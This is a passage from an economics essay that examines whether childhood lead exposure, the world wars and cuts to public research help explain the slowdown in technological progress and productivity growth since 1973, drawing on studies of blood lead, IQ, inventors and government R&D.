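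Bishop cites research by James Flynn, who found that average intelligence scores of young adults in Japan, France, Germany and the Netherlands rose by more than a standard deviation after the war. Europeans also kept getting taller, whereas white Americans born between about 1955 and 1974 did not. Yet productivity growth in Western Europe and Japan fell by half or more. Much of that slowdown came from the end of catch-up growth, and some of it may have come from weaker American invention, but a decline among American children can't have made European and Japanese workers less capable. However, Reynolds cites work showing unusually high mortality among baby boomers in Canada, so the decline in health may not have been limited to the United States.

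Weaker cohorts of researchers would have only a small effect on estimates of β. Suppose that by the 2000s every American researcher was 25% less effective than the old trend would have implied, as the wages of men born in 1965 might suggest. The fall in research productivity since the 1930s would then be 31-fold instead of 41-fold, and β would drop from 3.4 to about 3.1. For β to be near 1, researchers would have to be less than a tenth as effective as their predecessors, and nothing in the test scores, wages or health of these cohorts suggests a decline of that size.

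## Childhood lead exposure

Reynolds considers lead from car exhaust one of the two most plausible causes of the decline among Americans born after 1947. It's also an obvious possible cause of the technological slowdown, because lead damages young brains and cars spread it through almost every rich country after World War II.

Lead could have slowed technological progress only if children absorbed a lot of it, it did lasting harm to their minds, and that harm left fewer or weaker inventors early enough to explain the slowdown. There is little doubt that children absorbed a lot of lead, and there is fairly good evidence that it harmed them, though researchers disagree about how much. There is much less evidence about its effect on inventors, and the dates don't fit a slowdown that began in 1973.

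### Petrol, paint and pipes

American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and from about the 1940s it was the main source of lead in children's blood. By then, paint makers were already using much less lead. Nevin (2000) gives government figures for the lead used in petrol and paint in *How Lead Exposure Relates to Temporal Changes in IQ, Violent Crime*.

| Period | Lead in petrol (thousand tons) | Lead in paint per home (pounds) |
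|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | no data | 110 |
| 1920s | no data | 87 |
| 1930s | no data | 42 |
| 1940s | 672 | 22 |
| 1950s | 1,565 | 7 |
| 1960s | 2,171 | 3 |
| 1970s | 2,430 | 1 |
| 1980s | 662 | no data |

The paint column shows the amount of white lead Americans used in each period, divided by the number of occupied homes at the end of that period. Before 1906 nearly all house paint contained white lead, but manufacturers gradually replaced it with zinc and titanium compounds. Many houses built before about 1920 also got their water through lead pipes.

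American children's exposure to lead probably fell in the early twentieth century, as newer homes had less lead in their paint and plumbing, until leaded petrol raised it again. We can't be sure, because old paint stays on walls for decades and nobody tested large numbers of children at the time.

Governments were slow to act on childhood lead poisoning. In 1904 Australian research linked lead paint to childhood poisoning, but American health officials worried only about severe cases until the middle of the century, according to *Do Low Levels of Blood Lead Reduce Children's Future Test Scores?* (Aizer, Currie and colleagues, 2018). In 1970 the US Surgeon General called lead poisoning a national health problem, and regulators then began to remove lead from paint and petrol.

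### Lead in children's blood

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much lead Americans absorbed. It uses a national health survey that took blood from 11,616 children aged one to four between 1976 and 2016. In 2015, American doctors treated 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) in a child as a reason for concern, and they have since lowered the threshold to 3.5 µg/dL.

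McFarland and colleagues used petrol sales to estimate American children's blood lead in each year back to 1940, because no nationally representative survey of blood lead exists from before 1976. They based the estimates on data from 1976 to 1993, when blood lead closely matched the amount of leaded petrol that Americans burned each year.

| Year of birth | Share above 5 µg/dL in early childhood | Turned or will turn 40 in |
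|---|---|---|
| 1940–1945 | 51% | 1980–1985 |
| 1946–1950 | 63% | 1986–1990 |
| 1951–1955 | 90% | 1991–1995 |
| 1956–1960 | 94% | 1996–2000 |
| 1961–1965 | 97% | 2001–2005 |
| 1966–1975 | 100% | 2006–2015 |
| 1976–1980 | 99% | 2016–2020 |
| 1981–1985 | 73% | 2021–2025 |
| 1986–1990 | 37% | 2026–2030 |
| 1996–2000 | 13% | 2036–2040 |

The figures for children born since the mid-1970s are reliable because they come from blood tests. The earlier figures are less certain because they don't account separately for lead from paint and pipes, so they probably understate the exposure of children born in the 1940s. McFarland and colleagues reply that in many countries blood lead rose and fell closely with the use of leaded petrol. This is good evidence that petrol mattered, but it doesn't show how much lead earlier children got from other sources. Lead can explain a slowdown only if each generation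 was more exposed than the one before, and exposure may have risen less than the table suggests.

### From blood lead to IQ

McFarland and colleagues converted blood lead into lost IQ points using *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear 2005), which combined seven studies that followed a total of 1,333 children from birth or infancy. Children with blood lead of 30 µg/dL had IQs 6.9 points lower than children with 2.4 µg/dL. (IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.) The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points. Going from 2.5 to 5 µg/dL therefore lowers IQ about as much as going from 15 to 30.

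McFarland and colleagues multiplied the IQ loss at each blood lead level by the number of people who had been at that level, and added up the results. They estimate that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. The average loss was 4.8 points for people born from 1961 to 1965, 5.9 for those born from 1966 to 1970, and 5.7 for those born from 1971 to 1975.

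The total is large mainly because there are so many Americans. It was also calculated from Lanphear's curve rather than measured, so if the curve is wrong, the total is too.

### Does the harm last?

The best evidence that lead's effects last into middle age comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed about a thousand people born in 1972 and 1973. Rich and poor children there had similar amounts of lead in their blood, which makes it easier to separate lead's effects from those of poverty. In most places, poor children have more lead in their blood and also do worse on tests for other reasons.

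Reuben, Caspi and colleagues studied 565 people whose blood lead had been measured at age 11 (*Association of Childhood Blood Lead Levels With Cognitive Function and Socioeconomic Status*, 2017). Their average level was 11 µg/dL. For each additional 5 µg/dL, IQ at age 38 was 1.61 points lower, after adjusting for childhood IQ, mother's IQ and family social position. Participants who had been above 10 µg/dL lost an average of 1.7 IQ points between childhood and adulthood, while the others gained 1.2.

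Lead was almost unrelated to the children's IQ at seven and nine (a correlation of −0.03) and only weakly related to it at 38 (−0.11), when it accounted for about 1% of the variation. Harm that appears so late is odd if lead mainly damages toddlers, but it would fit Bishop's finding that the American pupils whose scores fell had started school well and lost ground after about age nine.

*Pediatric Exposures to Neurotoxicants*, a review of imaging studies, reports that brain scans at age 45 also showed a slightly smaller cortical surface and hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, in participants exposed to more lead as children. Their brains looked about nine months older for each additional 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood as children.

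### Does something else explain the link?

Critics argue that studies confound the effects of lead with those of poverty and parents' ability. *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning* (Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies of IQ, reading and mathematics to see how much this matters. On the IQ scale, each doubling of blood lead went with scores about 2.4 points lower on average. Adjusting for parents' education, family income and the tendency of journals to publish striking results reduced this to about 1.6 points. A fuller adjustment, aimed at poorer countries, reduced it to 1.2, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero.

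Small studies tended to report the largest effects. For example, *Blood Lead Concentrations < 10 μg/dL and Child Intelligence* followed 194 children and found that those with blood lead between 5 and 9.9 µg/dL scored 4.9 IQ points lower than those below 5, after adjusting for the mother's IQ and the home environment. If the more exposed children had about twice as much lead, this gap is about four times the loss that Crawfurd and colleagues' lowest estimate implies.

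The apparent harm per microgram also grows as children's exposure falls. Nevin quotes a review in which each additional microgram per decilitre was associated with a loss of 0.23 IQ points where children averaged more than 15 µg/dL, 0.32 points where they averaged less, and 0.58 points in the only study with an average below 10. Either a logarithmic curve or confounding would produce this pattern. If poor children score five points lower for reasons other than lead, each microgram will seem to do more damage as the difference in lead between rich and poor children shrinks.

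Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020), in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*, reanalysed the seven studies behind Lanphear's curve. They conclude that the mother's IQ, her education and the home environment may outweigh or obscure the effect of lead below 5 µg/dL. They still estimate that a child with 10 µg/dL loses 2.0 IQ points if the relationship is linear, or 8.2 if it is logarithmic. Their models also give some strange results, such as lower scores for children of more educated mothers at three of the seven sites.

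Their criticism is most relevant to children today, who have very little lead in their blood. American children in the late 1970s averaged about 15 µg/dL, so for them the shape of the dose-response curve matters more than whether lead did any harm.

### Natural experiments

Some government decisions changed children's lead exposure without changing their families, which helps to separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. Sweden cut the maximum lead allowed in petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. Exposure fell much more in neighbourhoods with heavy traffic than in quiet ones, so researchers could compare children born in the same neighbourhood a few years apart.

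In *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood*, Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling (2017) studied how childhood lead exposure affected 800,000 children later in life. They measured local lead using moss, which has no roots and so absorbs lead only from the air. Children who grew up with less lead got better grades, were more likely to finish school and were less likely to commit crimes. Boys benefited more than girls. The effects were much weaker at blood lead levels below about 3 to 5 µg/dL.

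They found no clear effect on cognitive ability, though. Lead seemed to act mainly through personality, by making young men less persevering and less emotionally stable. *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009), an earlier version of part of this work, had also reported gains in cognitive ability from lower exposure. The later version also found little sign that lead affected earnings between the ages of 29 and 40, although many Swedes start their careers late. The published version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2020), attributes a sizeable share of the effect on education and crime to personality.

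The Swedish children averaged less than 10 µg/dL even before the cuts, so American children may have suffered harm that the Swedish children did not. Research also takes perseverance as well as intelligence, so lead could have made people worse inventors without lowering their IQ.

Aizer and colleagues studied Rhode Island children born between 1997 and 2005, most of whom had several blood tests. They used one test to correct for errors in another, and estimated that reducing blood lead by 1 µg/dL lowered the share of children with very poor reading scores by about one percentage point, from a base of 12%. Estimates based on a programme that made landlords clean up lead paint were larger but less precise. These results concern the lowest-scoring children, so they provide little evidence about future inventors.

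Both studies found larger effects with these methods than by simply comparing children with more and less lead. Crawfurd and colleagues found the same in every natural experiment where they could make the comparison. A likely reason is that a single blood test is a poor guide to years of exposure, since half the lead leaves the blood in about five weeks. Such errors make lead look less harmful than it is, so they may offset some of the confounding.

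Lead very probably causes some lasting harm, but McFarland and colleagues' figures could easily be too high. If each doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by 1.2 points instead of 1.9, the average loss falls from 2.6 points to about 1.7, and from 5.9 to about 4 for people born in the late 1960s.

Scores for the whole population are another reason for caution. Nevin cites James Flynn's finding that American IQ scores rose at a roughly steady rate of about 0.3 points a year from 1932 to 1989. If petrol lead had lowered a generation's IQ by six points, the rise should have slowed noticeably as exposure increased. In Iowa, school leavers' scores did fall after 1967, but the fall ended in 1980, with students born in about 1962. The children most exposed to lead were born over the next thirteen years or so, and their scores should have been lower still if lead had caused the fall.

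### Fewer exceptional people

As with the fall in test scores, a loss of a few points matters much more if progress depends on a small number of exceptionally able people.

An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the average of 100, and about 1 person in 740 scores higher. If everyone loses 6 points, the average falls to 94 and 145 is 3.4 standard deviations above it. Only about 1 person in 3,000 then scores above 145, a fall of 75%. About 4.2 million Americans from each birth year in the late 1960s were alive in 2015, so a 6-point loss would have reduced the number above 145 in each birth year from about 5,600 to 1,400.

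| IQ above | Share of people without the loss | Fall if everyone loses 2.6 points | Fall if everyone loses 4 points | Fall if everyone loses 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 in 6 | 24% | 35% | 49% |
| 130 | 1 in 44 | 35% | 49% | 64% |
| 145 | 1 in 740 | 44% | 60% | 75% |
| 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 53% | 69% | 83% |

This is the best argument for taking lead seriously as a cause of the slowdown, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that ability follows a bell curve even at the very top, which is hard to check because so few people are that able. Another is that the most able children lost as much ability as other children. In the late 1970s, blood lead averaged 14.9 µg/dL in white American children and 20.8 in black children, and children in city centres breathed more exhaust than those in the suburbs. If future inventors came mostly from comfortable suburbs, lead would have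 affected them less than it affected the average child.

The most doubtful assumption is that only people above the cut-off contribute. Someone who scores 141 instead of 147 can probably still invent things. Suppose instead that a researcher's expected output doubles with every 15 points of IQ. A loss of 6 points would then reduce total output by 24%, and a loss of 2.6 points by 11%. If output rises tenfold with every 15 points, the reductions are 60% and 33%. A loss of 6 points would reduce output by 75% only if output rose 32-fold with every 15 points.

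### Who becomes an inventor?

Studies of inventors suggest that ability matters a lot but doesn't work as a cut-off. In Finland, Philippe Aghion and colleagues matched men's patents to the intelligence tests they had taken as conscripts. Men with higher scores were much more likely to become inventors, especially if they did well at visual and spatial reasoning. In the United States, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children who were good at mathematics at about age eight were also more likely to become inventors.

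But the American study found that opportunity also mattered a great deal. Children from the richest 1% of families were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, and much of the gap remained between children with similar mathematics scores. So there must be many people who have the ability to invent but never do. If lead reduced the number of very able people, a country could offset some of the loss by giving more of those who remained a chance to invent, as the United States did when more women became inventors.

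Most researchers also can't have an IQ above 145, because there aren't enough such people. The United States had nearly a million scientists and engineers in research in 1987. If 1 worker in 740 scored above 145, the workforce had about 160,000 such people, enough to fill one research job in six even if all of them had gone into research. Lead would therefore have lowered the average ability of researchers rather than greatly reducing their number.

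None of this evidence measures lead's effect on invention directly, and a few hundred exceptional people may matter more than everyone else. Lead could therefore have inflated estimates of β, which measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If lead made researchers in the 2000s 75% less effective and did not affect researchers in the 1930s, the fall in research productivity would be about 10-fold instead of 41-fold, and β would drop from 3.4 to about 2.1. If lead made them 24% less effective, β would be about 3.1. Even under the extreme assumption of 75%, discoveries got much harder to make.

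### Petrol lead came too late

A researcher who was 40 in 1973 was born in 1933, before leaded petrol had become the main source of children's lead. Even an inventor who got a first patent at 29 in 1973 was born in 1944, when McFarland and colleagues estimate that only about half of children had blood lead above 5 µg/dL. The cohort with the greatest losses was three to seven years old in 1973. Inventions also take years to affect productivity, so the researchers responsible for the technology of 1973 were mostly even older.

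Lead could have reduced ordinary workers' productivity sooner, but not by 1973, and the effect would have been small. If lead had lowered the average ability of the whole workforce by 4 points between 1973 and 2000, which is generous, Bishop's estimate of how ability affects productivity implies that workers would have been about 5.6% less productive. With labour at two-thirds of costs, TFP growth would have been about 0.14 percentage points a year lower, roughly a tenth of the slowdown. By the same method, a loss of 4.8 points accounts for only about a quarter of the wage gap that Reynolds found for men born in 1965.

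Petrol lead fits the second slowdown, which began in about 2004, much better than the first, because the people with the most lead turned 40 between 2006 and 2015. But the effect still seems too small, because their predecessors had been exposed too. Suppose the average researcher in 2010 had lost 2 more IQ points to lead than the average researcher in 2000, and that a researcher's output doubles with every 15 points. Research would have been 9% less productive, which would have lowered TFP growth from 1.03% a year to about 0.94%, whereas it actually fell to 0.40%.

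### Older sources of lead

Perhaps the damage to the researchers of 1973 came from pipes and paint instead. There is some evidence that pipes did harm. Aizer and colleagues describe work by Joseph Ferrie, Karen Rolf and Werner Troesken, who found that American soldiers in the Second World War did worse on the army's intelligence test if they had been exposed to water from lead pipes. Lee, Lee and Warren (2021), in *Childhood Lead Exposure and Cognitive Functioning Among Older Adults*, found that Americans born between 1924 and 1940 had worse cognitive function in old age if they came from cities whose water contained more lead. They used the 1940 census to find where people had lived as children, then looked up each city's pipes and water chemistry.

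These people were the right age to account for the slowdown, since they were between 33 and 49 in 1973. But lead can explain it only if they were also exposed to more lead as children than earlier researchers were, and they were probably exposed to less. Someone who was 40 in 1945 was born in 1905, when nearly all house paint contained white lead and builders were still fitting lead pipes. That generation worked during the fastest technological progress in American history. If childhood lead strongly affected the rate of progress, research should have improved between the 1940s and the 1970s, as people who had grown up with less lead took over.

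This argument isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how much lead was in children's blood in 1905. Still, a defender of the lead explanation would have to show that exposure rose sharply among children born in the 1920s and 1930s, and the figures for paint suggest that it fell.

### Countries with different amounts of lead

Countries used different amounts of lead and stopped using it at different times, so comparing them is another way to test whether lead caused the slowdown. Sweden banned lead paint in the 1920s, about fifty years before the United States, and its children had lower blood lead than American children even before the countries cut lead in petrol. If lead had been a main cause of the slowdown, Sweden should have largely escaped it, but productivity growth there also fell in the 1970s.

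Japan took the lead out of ordinary petrol in the mid-1970s. The European Union didn't ban leaded petrol until 2000, although many members had cut its lead content well before then. But Japanese productivity growth fell by at least as much as American growth, and Japan has had no revival to match its early switch to unleaded petrol.

Such comparisons are rough, because rich countries share technology and catch-up growth was ending in Europe and Japan. But even with shared technology, lead doesn't explain the timing of the slowdown, because American researchers had not yet absorbed much petrol lead when all these countries slowed down.

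### The recovery that should follow

American children's average blood lead fell from 14.6 µg/dL in 1976 to 2.8 in 1990. Crawfurd and colleagues' cautious estimate implies that the drop raised their ability by about 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points. On a bell curve, that gain roughly doubles the number of people above 145. If the lead explanation is right and progress depends heavily on such people, progress should speed up as this less-exposed generation replaces the one before it.

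The recovery should be starting about now. Americans born in 1990 turned 36 in 2026, and those born in the early 1980s are already in their forties. The effect should grow through the 2030s as people exposed to less and less lead reach their most productive years. The wider population will recover more slowly. McFarland and colleagues project that the average loss will still be about 2 IQ points in 2030, because many people who grew up with leaded petrol will still be alive.

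The faster growth in American productivity since 2019 is weak evidence of a recovery in ability, since much of it may come from spending on equipment. If less lead exposure has raised ability, new researchers should also have improved, and so far there is no sign that they have. In Ekerdt and Wu's data, inventors who began patenting in the 2010s received fewer early citations than those who began in the 1980s. Someone who started at 29 in 2015 was born in 1986, when far fewer children had high blood lead than in the 1950s. The growing burden of knowledge, or the recruitment of less able researchers, may have hidden the benefit of less lead, but if so, those causes had a larger effect than the fall in lead.

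Comparing people of the same age and nationality would test whether lead reduced invention better than comparing national productivity. The Swedish children whom Grönqvist and colleagues followed are now in their forties and fifties, old enough that most have made any inventions they ever will. If men born just after the 1980 cut in petrol lead have more patents than men born just before it, and the difference appears only in neighbourhoods that once had a lot of lead, lead probably reduced invention. The size of the difference would also show how steeply invention depends on whatever lead damages.

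## The world wars

The world wars, unlike lead from petrol, came early enough to affect technology in 1973. Some people think military research sped technology up, and that progress slowed when governments cut spending on it. Others think progress slowed because the wars had killed, expelled or isolated scientists, and rich countries later lacked the discoveries those scientists would have made. It's also possible that nothing went wrong after 1973, and that growth had been unusually fast before then only because countries were recovering from the wars.

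There is fairly good evidence that government research mattered, although the Cold War did more to drive that research than either world war did. Postwar recovery and the loss of scientists explain much less of the slowdown.

### Armies as early customers

In *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*, Ruttan (2006) credits the American military with a leading part in developing six technologies: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and satellites. New technologies are often too expensive for ordinary customers. If an army buys them anyway, manufacturers learn with practice to make them more cheaply, and civilians start buying them too.

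By 1953 the US Army was paying for about half of transistor development at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm. As late as 1960, military and related customers bought almost 80% of all semiconductors. The armed forces also preferred to have a second supplier for each part, which helped new firms learn the technology. Similarly, Boeing doubted that it could recover the cost of developing its 707 airliner until the Air Force ordered a jet tanker.

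Ruttan expected American growth to slow because the military would support less long-term technology development. After the Cold War, defence purchases fell to less than half of their 1985 peak, and the armed forces focused more on short-term needs. He doubted that private companies would take over this work, since few can wait twenty years for a return.

Brauer (2007), in *Review article*, judged Ruttan's research too casual to support his conclusions. Evidence that an army paid for early computers doesn't show how much longer they would have taken without its funding. Private companies also made some of the crucial inventions, including the transistor. Modern AI partly contradicts Ruttan's forecast. Private companies have paid for most of its recent development, although the Defense Department had supported AI research since the early 1960s.

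The dates don't fit well either. Military purchases peaked in 1985, in the middle of a long period of slow growth, and growth recovered in the 1990s after purchases had fallen. Ruttan could reply that military spending takes decades to affect productivity, and that the 1990s revival depended on computers and networks the armed forces had paid for much earlier. But if the delay is that long, growth in the 1970s should have been strong, because the United States did far more military research in the 1940s and 1950s than ever before.

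### Wartime research contracts

Before the Second World War, the American government paid for very little research outside agriculture. In 1940 President Roosevelt set up a committee to hire universities and companies for war research, and it soon grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development. By 1945 the office had signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the highest share during the Cold War. The contracts helped develop radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb.

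In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) tested whether this research had lasting effects. They grouped American patents into clusters by technology and county, and compared clusters that had done a lot of contract research with those that had done none. Before the war, patenting had followed similar trends in both. By 1970, the clusters with the most war research were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the others. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where scientists had worked on radar, inventors filed about ten times as many electronics patents in 1960 as before the war.

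New firms started up in these places or moved there, and inventors increasingly built on the work of others nearby. Later government grants to the same places and patents by the wartime contractors don't seem to explain the difference. Gross and Sampat also found that in the technologies with the most war research, American patenting grew over 50% more after the war than patenting in Britain and France.

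This is good evidence that war research had a lasting effect on what Americans invented. It's weaker evidence that they invented more in total, because some of the people who went into electronics would otherwise have invented something else.

War research also does little to explain the slowdown. The gap between the clusters was still growing in 1970, when the patent data end, so the effect of war research doesn't seem to have been fading just before productivity growth fell. War research also pushed American invention towards electronics, where progress stayed fast after 1973.

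### The cost of mobilisation

The war also forced American manufacturers to make weapons, and many economists have thought that this taught them to produce more efficiently. In one ten-month period, shipyards halved the hours they needed to build a Victory cargo ship.

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the Second World War mostly interrupted technological progress. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) estimates that TFP in American manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, or about 44% in total, then fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948, or about 9% in total. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that TFP fell faster during the fighting, by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944.

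Factories had to switch suddenly to products they had never made, and they often ran short of materials or hoarded them. Workers learned quickly, but much of what they learned applied only to particular weapons, which the country stopped making in 1945.

Field uses bombers to explain how people could overlook a fall in productivity. In the example, a factory gets steadily better at building the B-24, then switches to the larger B-29. Costs jump at the switch and then fall again. Productivity rises for each bomber taken alone, yet the factory may be no more efficient at the end than at the start. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, so the factory was as efficient as before only if a B-29 was worth three B-24s. If it was worth two, each dollar bought a third less.

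Productivity figures for the war years are uncertain because nobody can say exactly how much one weapon was worth relative to another, such as a B-29 bomber relative to a B-24. Comparing 1941 with 1948 is more reliable because the economy was mostly producing civilian goods in both years. Only 2.5% of US military spending from 1941 to 1945 took place in 1941.

*The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (Field, 2003) argues that technology advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of American history, despite the Great Depression, and that Americans had laid most of the technical foundations for postwar growth before they entered the Second World War. Manufacturers increased their research staff from 10,918 in 1933 to 27,777 in 1940. Chemists developed nylon and Teflon, railways learned to carry goods with less equipment, and governments built the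 roads that later suburbs would need.

Robert Gordon gives the war more credit than Field does. In *Is US economic growth over?* (2012), he attributes the rapid growth between 1928 and 1950 partly to advances in the 1930s and partly to equipment that the government paid for during the war. He and Field may both be partly right. Government-built factories could have raised output per hour after the war without raising TFP, because TFP adjusts for the extra equipment.

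In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer reject Field's claim that the 1930s had the fastest growth of the century. They adjust more fully than he does for workers' rising education, and put TFP growth at 1.86% a year in 1929–41, 1.98% in 1948–60 and 2.21% in 1960–73. Their ranking is probably better than Field's because they measure labour in much the same way before and after the war. But their figures still support his main point, since American technology was already improving almost as fast before the war as after it.

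War research may still have been useful. Field's figures for factory efficiency end in 1948, and a discovery made in 1944 might not have raised productivity until the 1950s or later.

### Public research after the moon landing

American government spending on research kept growing for two decades after the war, first because of the Cold War and then because of the space race. It reached nearly 2% of GDP in the mid-1960s. Congress cut the space and defence agencies' research budgets once astronauts had reached the moon and the armed forces had their nuclear missiles, bombers and submarines.

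In *Jump-Starting America*, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson argue that the decline of public research helped cause the slowdown. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because public construction and corporate research also grew more slowly after the 1960s.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) provide a better test in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They examined all the major postwar changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies and picked out those that Congress seems to have made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each of these changes.

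More money for civilian research led to more patents, more science doctorates and higher total factor productivity (TFP). The effect on TFP became clear after 8 to 15 years. When the stock of public research grew by 1%, TFP eventually rose by about 0.2%. But state and local governments also tended to build more schools and roads after these budget increases, which accounts for part of that gain. Excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that a 1% larger stock of civilian public research raises TFP by about 0.06%.

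Growth of 8% a year in that stock adds about half a percentage point to TFP growth, and growth of 4% adds about a quarter of a point. In the United States, the stock's growth rate seems to have fallen from roughly 8% to 4% around 1970.

| Period | TFP growth a year | Points from civilian public research | Points from public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1969 | 1.98% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1970–1989 | 0.98% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
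| 1990–2009 | 1.15% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2010–2021 | 0.87% | 0.19 | 0.09 |

TFP growth fell by 1 percentage point between the first two periods. Slower growth in public research accounts for 0.22 to 0.25 points of this, or a fifth to a quarter, depending on how productive one assumes roads and other infrastructure to be. Arnaud Dyèvre used data on individual firms and estimated the share at about a third.

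Such a large effect from a small part of the economy is plausible because many firms can use a basic discovery. About 34% of federal civilian research spending goes to basic science, compared with 6% of company research spending. Companies mostly pay for work that will improve their own products.

The estimate depends heavily on the space race. NASA received most of the extra civilian money, and the results become less precise without the late 1950s and early 1960s. Leaving out NASA's budget gives a similar average effect but much more uncertainty.

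The effect of defence research on productivity is the biggest unknown. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear effect within 15 years, and their estimates range from harmful to very helpful. Secrecy may keep other people from using the results, and most of the money goes to developing particular weapons. But the benefits may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Enrico Moretti and colleagues found that defence research did raise productivity growth across rich countries. If they are right, public research could account for more than a quarter of the slowdown.

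Cuts to public research match the timing of the slowdown only roughly. If research takes 8 to 15 years to have a clear effect, cuts that began in the late 1960s would have done most of their damage from the mid-1970s. The cuts could help explain why growth stayed low, but not why it fell so quickly around 1973. Public research doesn't explain the revival of the 1990s either.

A cut in public research slows the growth of S, the effective research input in the idea production function. It therefore explains part of the slowdown even if discoveries did not get harder.

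### Scientists lost to the wars

The First World War seriously harmed science, even among scientists who never went near the fighting. From 1914 researchers in Britain and France had little contact with those in Germany and Austria-Hungary, and after the war the Allies boycotted scientists from the defeated countries until 1926.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists who had relied on the latest foreign research with those who had relied on the latest research from their own country. Scientists who lost access to foreign work published less in leading journals, produced less research that earned a Nobel nomination, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

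In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Fabian Waldinger used both events to compare the value of people and equipment. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 when it lost 10% of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still weaker in 1980. Losing a leading scientist did the most harm, because such people attract other good researchers.

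This is the best evidence that wartime losses could still have mattered after 1973. But Waldinger compared departments, and a department can stay weak for decades while other departments or countries do the work instead.

Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research elsewhere. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied German Jewish chemists who moved to the United States (*German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, 2014). After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, relative to the fields of other German chemists. This happened mainly because the émigrés drew more Americans into their fields. The expulsions hurt German science but helped American science, so they can't easily explain why American progress slowed.

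The wars also interrupted the training of young people who survived. Benjamin Jones, whose work *Scientific stagnation* quotes, found that future innovators generally made up the lost years after each war and so started later. The wars don't explain why innovators kept starting later over the rest of the century. The delay must have shortened some careers, but a student who was 20 when the war interrupted their degree in 1943 was between 30 and 45 from 1953 to 1968, when productivity was growing quickly.

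### From teachers to students

Deaths in the First World War also came at the wrong time to explain a slowdown after the 1970s. The British physicist Henry Moseley, who showed how to find an element's atomic number from its X-rays, died at Gallipoli in 1915 at the age of 27. He would have been in his mid-eighties in 1973. If such deaths prevented important discoveries, the effect should have appeared mostly from the 1920s to the 1950s, yet American technology improved unusually quickly in those decades.

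These losses could have caused a slowdown after 1973 only if their effects passed from teachers to students. Some students would have had to get a worse teacher or never enter research because a professor was missing, and those students would in turn have had to train fewer or weaker successors.

Waldinger found evidence for the first step in *Quality Matters* (2010). When German mathematics departments lost good professors, their doctoral students were less likely to publish their dissertations in leading journals or to become professors themselves.

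But the damage should shrink over time unless each generation passes on all of it. Suppose the Second World War removed 10% of the rich world's researchers, and half of any loss carries over to the next generation. Research input would be 10% lower in the 1950s and about 5% lower in the 1970s. With λ at 1, the 5% loss would reduce TFP growth from 1.89% a year to about 1.80%. Since the loss in the 1950s would have been twice as large, progress should have sped up by the 1970s as research recovered.

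The loss could have caused a slowdown only if it grew from one generation to the next. That might have happened if a few of the scientists who died would have founded fields that nobody else discovered. We can't rule this out, because nobody knows what they would have discovered. But universities trained record numbers of scientists in the 1950s and 1960s, so new scientists probably replaced most of the teachers who were lost.

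Comparisons between countries don't support this explanation either. Sweden stayed out of both wars, and the United States gained scientists from Europe, but productivity growth fell in both countries in the 1970s.

### Recovery from destruction

Perhaps the fast growth before 1973 was the exception. After a war, a country with ruined factories still has workers who know how to run them, so each new machine adds a lot to production. Growth is fast until the country has rebuilt, and then it returns to normal. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued in the 1960s that the postwar booms would end this way.

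Rebuilding was part of Western Europe's boom, but it should have finished well before 1973. Suppose that without the war, output per hour would have grown by 2% a year from 1938, and that in 1950 it was only back to its 1938 level. If it then grew by 5% a year, roughly its actual rate, it would have returned to the old path in about eight years, by 1958. Western Europe kept growing fast for another fifteen years. The bombed universities that Waldinger studied also suggest that countries can replace buildings fairly quickly.

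Catching up with the United States explains the later years better, because Western Europe and Japan had been behind even before the war. The end of catch-up growth probably explains much of their slowdown but less of the American one, because Americans were already using the most advanced technology and had much less to copy.

The United States is therefore the best test of whether fast postwar growth was just a recovery. The war left its factories and cities almost untouched, but its productivity growth fell sharply too.

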